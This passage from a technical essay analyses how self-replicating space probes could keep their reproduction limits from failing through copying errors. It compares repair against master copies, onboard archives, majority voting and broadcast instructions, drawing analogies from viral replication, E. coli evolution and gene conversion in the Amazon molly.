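A probe that has lost one of its two limits behaves normally and passes the fault to its descendants, any of which can lose the second limit thousands of generations later. If the average copy is 10,000 generations from the first probe, this makes escape about 20,000 times as likely as if both limits had to fail in the same copying. The builders can rely on the lower probability only if every probe tests both limits and doesn't reproduce when either has failed.

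Tying a single limit to essential machinery works differently. A designer could, for example, scramble the instructions for the furnace and use the text of the limit as the key, so that a changed limit would leave the probe with no usable furnace. Suppose that only one in 1,000 errors in the limit then leaves a probe that can still copy itself. The expected numbers of escapes are:

| Design | 10⁻¹¹ | 10⁻¹⁵ | 10⁻¹⁸ |
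| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One separate limit | 10,000 | 1 | 0.001 |
| One limit tied to essential machinery | 10 | 0.001 | 10⁻⁶ |
| Two limits that can fail at different times | 20 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Two limits that must fail in the same copy | 0.001 | 10⁻¹¹ | 10⁻¹⁷ |

Two limits that can fail at different times are far better than the tied limit when errors are rare, because the chance of escape falls with the square of the error rate. The tied limit does slightly better when errors are common.

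The table assumes that the limits fail independently and that losing the first brings no advantage. If both relied on the same clock, one error in it could disable both, and the second limit would add almost no protection. A partial advantage from losing one limit would also be dangerous. Suppose one limit restricts the number of daughters and the other restricts where they may go, so that losing either lets a probe leave a few more descendants. If probes with one broken limit spread until they made up 1% of all copies, about 100 of them would lose the other limit at the highest error rate. If these probes replaced the originals early on, only one limit would be left to lose, and the expected number of escapes would return to about 10,000.

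Damaged versions of a tied limit don't build up, because most of its failures are fatal. When a fault occurs that would otherwise have caused runaway, the builders lose only a probe. At the highest error rate, only one copy in ten million would be lost this way.

The tie might loosen over time, though. Couce, Limdi and colleagues counted 557 genes that the ancestral *E. coli* needed to grow properly under the experiment's conditions. After 50,000 generations, 97 of them, or about 17%, had become dispensable in at least one population. Most of these changes occurred in a single population that had duplicated two long stretches of its DNA, one containing about 300 genes. Bacteria with a spare copy of a gene could survive the loss of the original.

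A probe whose blueprint had acquired a second, unscrambled set of furnace instructions could likewise lose its limit and go on copying itself. That error would lengthen the blueprint, which even a crude check could detect. Subtler changes would need time to accumulate. This might happen at an error rate of 10⁻¹¹, where a full lineage collects 200 errors, but at 10⁻¹⁵ only about one lineage in 50 would contain any error.

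## What repair against a master copy changes

Errors add up along a lineage because each probe takes its blueprint from its parent. Probes could avoid this by checking and restoring their working blueprints against a master copy, a reference version of the blueprint. If each copying adds an average of 0.01 harmful errors (U = 0.01), a thousand successive copyings add ten on average, and only about one lineage in 22,000 has none. A blueprint copied directly from an intact master has an average of 0.01 errors, even in the thousandth probe of a lineage.

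To prevent decay, probes would not have to consult the master every time. A lineage that went back to it after every 100 copyings would never average more than about one error. Very poor repair would also be enough. If repair removes a share r of the errors present at each copying, the average number settles at

U(1 − r) / r

With r = 1%, this is 0.99. So a repair system that misses 99 errors out of 100 still holds the damage at about one error per probe, as long as it misses them at random and checks for them again at the next copying.

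Errors that the repair can never detect stay in the lineage permanently. If one error in 1,000 were of this kind, a lineage crossing the galaxy in 20,000 short hops would collect only 0.2 of them on average.

### Likeness to the parent and likeness to the original

Luksha's classification of replicators, which Freitas and Merkle describe, separates these two ways of copying. He treats each machine as a point in a space of measurable characteristics, where the distance between two points is the difference between the machines. He compares a machine's distance from its parent, and its distance from the first machine of its kind, with D, the largest acceptable variation. This gives three main classes: exact replication, near replication of an ancestor and near replication of a parent.

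Limiting how far each probe may differ from its parent leads to a very different population from limiting how far it may differ from the first probe. If the limit is D from the parent, a probe after n rounds of copying may differ from the first one by as much as nD. If the limit is D from the first probe, any two probes are within 2D of each other, however many rounds of copying separate them.

Living cells mostly repair their DNA by comparing it with the parent's. When *E. coli* copies its DNA, the old strand carries chemical tags that the new strand briefly lacks. Repair proteins use these tags to identify the old strand and correct the new one to match it. Because this repair treats the old strand as correct, it preserves any mistake already there.

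Luksha also listed two cases he thought possible only in theory. In one, a lineage changes and then reproduces its new form exactly. He could not see how this would happen, because a system that had evolved that far could presumably evolve further. Probes with a corrupted master copy would fit this case, because each repair would restore the corrupted version. In the other, a lineage that has departed from the original occasionally returns to it, as a probe would if it consulted the master after a long gap.

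### Stamping machines and chains of copies

Virologists draw a similar distinction. When certain RNA viruses infect a cell, they make complementary strands of their genome and use those as templates for new genomes. In "stamping machine" replication, all the templates are copied from the genome that entered the cell. In geometric replication, the new genomes are also copied into further templates. *Mechanisms of viral mutation* describes these as the two ends of a continuum. The share of mutants after one infection equals the mutation rate under pure stamping machine replication, but under geometric replication it also depends on how many rounds of copying took place in the cell.

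Real viruses range between the two. Qβ, the virus whose RNA lost most of its genes in the test tube, is close to a stamping machine. *The Three Faces of Riboviral Spontaneous Mutation* reports that each new Qβ genome takes only two copyings, one to the complementary strand and one back. Martinez, Sardanyes Cayuela and colleagues (2011), in *Dynamics of a plant RNA virus intracellular accumulation*, estimated that turnip mosaic virus makes about 93% of its genomes this way.

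Poliovirus is near the other end. In *Experimentally guided models reveal replication principles that shape the mutation distribution*, Schulte, Draghi and colleagues (2015) measured the amounts of viral RNA and finished virus particles in infected cells over several hours, then fitted simulations to these measurements. In the best fits, the offspring were about five generations removed from the virus that had infected the cell, whereas a stamping machine would have given a figure close to one. The fitted values varied a good deal, but Schulte and colleagues found them strongly inconsistent with pure stamping.

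The stamping machine, which copies every genome from a single template, is more accurate than geometric replication but slower. *The evolutionary dynamics of viruses* points out that a single template adds genomes at a steady rate, while geometric replication speeds up as the copies make copies. If making one genome takes a minute, a single template needs 1,000 minutes to produce 1,000 genomes. Repeated doubling needs about ten minutes, but the genomes are on average five rounds of copying away from the original.

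Probes could largely avoid this trade-off because the slow part of their reproduction is building the machine, not copying the blueprint. They could therefore multiply geometrically while taking every blueprint from one master copy, if they could reach it.

Viruses cannot keep returning to one original, because the genome that infects the second cell is a descendant of the one that infected the first. Even under perfect "stamping machine" replication, in which every new genome in a cell is copied from the one that infected it, a lineage goes through 1,000 generations in 1,000 successive cells. Each new star is like a new cell for probes, and the outcome depends on whether they can still access the master copy there.

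### Where probes could find a master

Builders have at least four ways to make a reference available:

| Arrangement | What gets copied | What the probe has to trust | Signal time for a comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Archive at home | A fresh blueprint from the archive | The archive, its keepers and the radio link | Two years per light-year from home |
| Archive in each probe | The archive itself, from parent to daughter | The parent's archive | Less than a microsecond |
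| Vote among several copies | The version that most copies share | That most copies are right | Less than a microsecond on board, ten years with neighbours five light-years away |
| Broadcast to machines that store no blueprint | Nothing between parent and daughter | The transmitter and the receiver | No comparison, but the instructions are one year old per light-year |

An archive at home comes closest to a true master, because every restored blueprint is one copying away from it. A probe could send home a checksum of a few hundred bits and ask for the full blueprint only if it didn't match the archive's. The main problem is delay. With Kowald's initial copying time of 500 years, a probe within 250 light-years of home that sent its request on landing would have the answer by the time it finished building. At 1,000 light-years, it would have to hold back its finished daughters for another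 1,500 years.

Regional archives would shorten the wait. Home could send the blueprint to each archive directly, so they would not have to copy it from one another. In Kowald's figures, the fastest possible expansion covers five light-years in 1,000 years. A radio signal travels 200 times as fast, so the blueprint would always arrive before the probes. However, someone or something would have to build and maintain the archives.

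### The archive that travels with the probe

A probe that carries its own archive would keep one sealed copy of the blueprint and build from another. Comparing the two would be quick, because a signal crosses a ten-metre craft in about 30 billionths of a second, and reading a billion bits at a million bits per second takes 17 minutes.

Each daughter probe also needs an archive, which it gets from its parent. If copying the archive adds errors at the usual rate of U = 0.01 errors per copy, archives will contain an average of ten errors after 1,000 generations, and each probe will restore its working copy to match a damaged archive. A carried archive helps only if it is more accurate than an ordinary copy. The parent could compare the daughter's archive with its own several times before launch and rewrite any bit that differed. If this and careful storage reduced the archive's error rate to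 0.00001 per copy, 1,000 generations would add an average of 0.01 errors, the same as one ordinary copy from a true master.

*Tetrahymena*, a single-celled organism, carries something like an archive of its genome. It keeps one nucleus for reproduction and another for running the cell, and after mating it destroys the working nucleus and makes a new one from the reproductive one. Freitas and Merkle cite it as a natural example of a replicator that checks and edits its own data, because it deletes up to 15% of the DNA in the working nucleus and can recognise and remove foreign genes. The genes in the reproductive nucleus are silent during ordinary growth, so a harmful mutation there has no effect on the cell, and selection can't remove it, until the cell makes a new working nucleus. A probe's archive might have the same weakness.

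Another option is to make all the archives at home. If an unalterable plate holding the blueprint weighed one milligram, 100 billion plates would weigh 100 tonnes, less than a quarter as much as the factory in Freitas's 1980 design. The first probe would divide them among its daughters, which would divide them again, so every probe would have a first-generation copy. Like Marinko's imported parts, the plates would run out, but only after the probes had used one for every star. A more serious limit is that the plates would have to survive the whole journey. At 1% of the speed of light, a plate bound for the far side of the galaxy would spend ten million years in space. Each branch of the expansion would also need to receive the right number of plates in advance, and a probe destroyed by a grain of dust would lose the plates meant for its descendants.

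### Voting among copies

Without an archive, a probe can keep three copies of its blueprint and accept, for each bit, the value that at least two of them share. Let p be the probability that a given bit is wrong in any one copy. There are three ways for exactly two copies to be wrong and one way for all three to be, so the vote gives the wrong answer with probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

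When p is small, this is about 3p². With five copies, three have to fail together, and the probability is about 10p³.

If each bit in a copy has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, a billion-bit blueprint has about 1,000 wrong bits per copy. A majority vote among three copies leaves an average of 0.003 wrong bits, and a vote among five leaves 0.00000001. The computer also has to vote often enough that the same bit rarely goes wrong in a second copy before the first is repaired. If damage builds up steadily, voting twice as often among three copies halves the number of errors that get through. There are twice as many votes, but each finds half as much damage per copy and so fails only a quarter as often.

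Ellery and Eiben call this kind of repetition highly inefficient, and it does take far more storage than the error-correcting codes they also describe. They would still use it for functions that must not fail, such as the counter that limits the number of generations. They suggest five copies, following the example of the Space Shuttle's five redundant computers. They also mention *Deinococcus radiodurans*, a bacterium that survives extreme radiation and has an average of four to ten copies of its genome. It mends broken DNA using matching pieces from other copies, rather than by a vote among them.

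The formula 3p² assumes that each copy fails independently. A laboratory method for reading virus genes shows what can happen when this isn't true. *Heterogeneity of genetic sequence within quasi-species of influenza virus* describes reading the same molecule at least three times to reduce errors. With errors in about one letter in 1,000, two of three readings should share an error at the same position about once in a million letters. In a test, the rate was about one in 100,000, probably because some stretches of the sequence are hard to read correctly every time and because sample preparation sometimes multiplied an error until it was in the majority.

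Even a few shared errors can make voting much less reliable. If 1% of the errors in the earlier example hit the same bit in all three copies, ten wrong bits get through per blueprint instead of 0.003. Shared errors could come from a flaw in the memory chips, or from a parent that wrote all three copies from a single damaged one.

Probes could also compare blueprints with their neighbours and adopt the majority version. At five light-years, an exchange takes ten years, which is short compared with 500 years of building. But neighbours are usually relatives. If three sister probes vote, they remove an error that arose in one of them but keep any error that all three inherited from their parent. The vote can restore the blueprint of their last common ancestor, which may be very far from the original. In a region where escape variants had become the majority, voting would even remove the limits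 from the remaining sound probes.

### Broadcast instructions

The fourth arrangement, called a broadcast architecture, keeps no blueprint in the probe. A central transmitter sends out instructions, and the machines carry them out as they arrive. Freitas and Merkle describe the genome of such a replicator as external and not replicated. Copying errors therefore can't build up in the blueprint, although a worn tool can still make a worse tool.

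A probe that stores no blueprint can't reproduce without the transmitted instructions. To escape, it would have to gain the ability to record them and play them back, whereas a probe in the other arrangements can escape by losing a limit. The difficulty depends on the rest of the design. A probe sent to explore needs a large memory for its observations, and that memory could also hold a blueprint.

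The builders could also stop all reproduction by turning off the transmitter, though a machine 10,000 light-years away would keep receiving instructions for another 10,000 years. This dependence on the transmitter makes broadcasting an unreliable way to fill a galaxy, because the transmitter would have to operate for at least the 20 million years that Kowald's fault-free probes need for the crossing. The signal would also be a million times fainter at 10,000 light-years than at ten. Relay stations could strengthen it, but each would retransmit what it had received, creating another chain of copies. With 100 relays and 0.01 harmful errors added at each, the machines at the end of the chain would receive instructions containing one harmful error on average, unless the relays corrected the signal.

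Ellery and Eiben would build lunar machines that can receive but not transmit, to stop them from pooling their computing power. Such machines could listen to a broadcast but could not request a blueprint from home or vote with their neighbours. They also could not send a corrupted blueprint to other machines.

### How the Amazon molly repairs itself without a master

Organisms have no master copy of their genome, but many have more than one copy of each gene. In gene conversion, a cell overwrites a stretch of one DNA copy with the matching stretch from another. The best evidence that this can slow the ratchet now comes from the Amazon molly, the all-female fish that has survived longer than expected under the ratchet.

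Each Amazon molly has two sets of chromosomes, which descend from a single cross between two other species at least 100,000 years ago. Simulations had predicted that the fish would last less than 10,000 years. *Quantifying the threat of extinction from Muller's ratchet* notes that the fish carries about as many embryos as a closely related sexual species, which was already a sign that something was wrong with the prediction.

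In *Gene conversion empowers natural selection in a clonal fish species*, Ricemeyer, Schaefer and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the Amazon molly's two sets of chromosomes separately and compared them with the genomes of both parent species. The molly had accumulated mutations faster than its sexual relatives, but it showed no excess of protein-altering mutations. Gene conversion had affected an average of 6.3% of the genome in the 19 wild fish they examined. Ordinary recombination was extremely rare, with only one clear case in the genome they assembled.

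They then looked for places where gene conversion had acted on a recent mutation. It had restored the older version in 178,605 cases and replaced the older version with the mutation in 16,801. They attribute the difference to selection. Each conversion produces a fish with either no copies of the mutation or two, and fish with two copies of a harmful mutation leave fewer descendants.

Selection may not explain the whole ten-to-one ratio, because many of the affected sites probably matter little to the fish. Stronger evidence for selection is that gene conversion had eliminated mutations likely to wreck a protein more often than other mutations, and had rarely spread them.

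Refractor's news report *This all-female fish species reproduces without sex by cloning itself* describes gene conversion as a way for the fish to fix problems in their genomes. The process is less like proofreading than this suggests. If one of two copies contains an error and a cell overwrites either copy at random, the result is equally likely to contain no errors or two, so the average is still one. As with recombination, the benefit comes only when selection favours the undamaged genomes.

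The human Y chromosome has a similar arrangement. Most of it has no partner to recombine with, but it contains several large palindromes, pairs of long sequences that are mirror images of each other. Gene conversion between the two arms keeps them almost identical and may protect the genes they contain. However, the matching arms sometimes join incorrectly and produce a badly rearranged chromosome, which can cause infertility.

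### Neighbours as a source of spare parts

Two probes whose blueprints differ at one bit are in the same position as the two DNA copies. They can detect that one blueprint is wrong, but not which one. If they choose between them at random, they are as likely to spread an error as to erase it. Selection could then remove the errors, as it seems to have done in the fish, but only if the damaged probes left noticeably fewer descendants. It would also favour any exchange that spread a broken limit. Freitas and Merkle likewise consider replicators safer if different kinds cannot exchange genetic information.

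With a small amount of trusted information, probes could repair their blueprints from neighbours whose own copies were unreliable. If the builders divided a billion-bit blueprint into 1,000 sections and gave each a 256-bit checksum, the list of checksums would be about a four-thousandth as long as the blueprint. A probe with a damaged section could ask one neighbour after another until it received a version that matched the checksum. Three damaged probes could then rebuild a perfect blueprint, as long as each section was intact in at least one of them.

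The list is now the master copy. Each probe still gets it from its parent, but it is short enough to store in many copies or to engrave on something that radiation can't easily alter.

### When the master is wrong

An ordinary copying error affects one probe and its descendants, while an error in a shared master affects every probe that consults it. Suppose a blueprint has a one in a million chance of containing an error that disables the limit on copying. If 100 billion probes each run this risk independently, about 100,000 of them will lose the limit. If they all use one master with the same risk, almost certainly none will lose it, but there is a one in a million chance that all 100 billion will.

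The average number of altered probes is the same whether the probes share a master copy or face separate risks of error. A shared master is much safer for a builder who fears runaway, because it cuts the chance of any escape from near certainty to one in a million. A builder who mainly wants the expansion to survive might prefer separate risks, because a fatal error in the shared master could stop every lineage that relied on it, while scattered fatal errors would remove only 100,000 probes.

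The master can also decay gradually. A single archive is effectively a population of one, so selection has no less damaged version to favour. If the archive acquired one uncorrected harmful error every million years, it would contain about 20 by the end of a 20-million-year expansion. In the earlier example with 1.33 working descendants per probe, 29 errors that each reduce that number by 1% would make the population shrink. Repair would have moved the ratchet from the probes to the archive, where it would advance with time instead of with each copying. Keepers could slow it by holding several archives in different places and comparing them, which is much easier for one institution than for 100 billion probes.

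### Probes that skip the repair

Checking takes time, so a probe that leaves it out may reproduce faster. Its descendants then collect errors, but not immediately.

If repair uses 1% of a probe's output, a variant that skips it starts with a 1% advantage. With U = 0.01 and a 1% loss per error, its line loses 0.01% of its fitness at each copying, ignoring selection among its own members. The advantage lasts for 100 copyings, by which time the line has grown to only about 1.65 times its initial size relative to the others. It then shrinks, returning to its initial relative size after 200 copyings and continuing to decline.

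The result is very different if repair takes 10% of the copying time. A variant that skips it then keeps its advantage for 1,000 copyings, and would replace all its competitors long before then. It might even stay ahead after that, because in a large, crowded population selection holds the loss from errors at about U, here 1%, which is much less than the variant gains by skipping repair. Repair can therefore compete in such a population only if the time it takes slows growth less than the errors it prevents would. At U = 0.01, that limits repair to about five years of a 500-year copying.

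An archive at home would fail this test badly. A probe 1,000 light-years away needs 2,500 years per hop, including the journey, if it waits for a reply, and 1,000 if it doesn't, so probes that skip the check would spread two and a half times as fast. The delay would come from waiting for the reply, so probes would gain much less by skipping checks they can do on board.

Living things don't always keep their most accurate way of copying. Poliovirus makes many of its copies from other copies, which is faster but adds errors, while turnip mosaic virus mostly does not, and both methods can succeed. In the long-running *E. coli* experiment, bacteria with high mutation rates also kept gaining fitness, probably because they produced more helpful mutations rather than because they saved time on repair. A probe with a broken checker could benefit both from faster copying and from more helpful mutations.

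Designers could make skipping the check against the master copy impossible, rather than just disadvantageous, by tying it to essential machinery. For example, a probe might be unable to read its furnace instructions until it had completed the comparison. Broadcasting the blueprint prevents skipping without such a link, because a machine that stores no blueprint has nothing to build from if it ignores the signal.

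### The variants that remain

Preventing decay requires a different repair schedule from preventing escape. Returning to the master every 100 copyings is enough to keep the average below about one error. But an escape variant that doubled its numbers at each copying would have more than 1,000 descendants after ten copyings, and would fill every place it could reach well before the 100th. To prevent escape, each probe has to check its copy against the master before it builds anything.

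In the earlier example, one copy in ten million lost its limit, and the expansion produced about 10,000 escape variants. If every probe checks itself against the master copy and the check misses one such error in a million, the expected number of escape variants falls to 0.01.

That figure assumes that the check always works. If one copy in ten million also loses the check permanently, and the average copy is 10,000 generations from the first probe, then about one probe in 1,000 has no working check. These probes can no longer repair errors in their limit, and about ten of them will lose the limit too over the whole expansion. Repair cuts the number of escapes by a factor of 1,000, and nearly all the remaining escapes come from lineages in which repair had already failed.

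The ratchet would start again in lineages without a working check. At U = 0.01, with 1.33 working descendants per sound probe, such a line would average 29 errors and begin to shrink after about 2,900 copyings, by which time it could have covered as much as 14,500 light-years. Its decay would hardly affect the expansion, since 99.9% of probes would still have a working check, but escapes from such lines could affect it a great deal.

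Repair also changes what selection can act on. As long as the master is sound, the check restores every probe with a faster furnace, a missing telescope or a broken limit before it can pass on the change. Probes can then inherit only differences that the check doesn't cover, such as a fault in a tool, a setting the probe has learned or a change to the checker itself. A variant might also change which reference is used or what it contains. A small change might make a probe compare itself with its own memory instead of the archive, so it would always find a perfect match. If probes could write to a regional archive, a variant that stored its own blueprint there would spread to every probe that came for repairs, even if it reproduced no faster than they did.

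### Tests with planted errors

Sardanyés and Elena (2011), in *Quasispecies Spatial Models for RNA Viruses with Different Replication Modes*, simulated viruses that spread across a two-dimensional surface and copied themselves either geometrically or as stamping machines. A version for probes could add an archive at the starting point and make each probe's wait for a reply proportional to its distance from the archive. If the argument about delay is right, probes that skip the check should be rare near the archive and take over farther out.

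Experimenters should record each program's distance from its parent and from the original, following Luksha's scheme. Measuring only the distance from the parent would make slow drift look like accurate copying. They should also plant known errors separately in the working copy, the archive and the checking program. The theory predicts that errors in the working copy will disappear at the next check, errors in the archive will spread to every program that uses it, and errors in the checking program will have no visible effect until further errors build up. Experimenters could then vary the burden of checking and see whether programs stop checking when that burden is close to U.

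The independence of voting copies is easier to test in hardware. Engineers could irradiate three memories, built like a probe's, until about one bit in 1,000 had flipped in each. If the errors were independent, the majority would be wrong at about 3,000 of a billion bit positions. If 1% of the errors hit all three memories at once, it would be wrong at about 13,000, so a single test could easily reveal the difference. The engineers would have to repeat the test with memories built by an automated factory, since the factory might give all three the same flaw.
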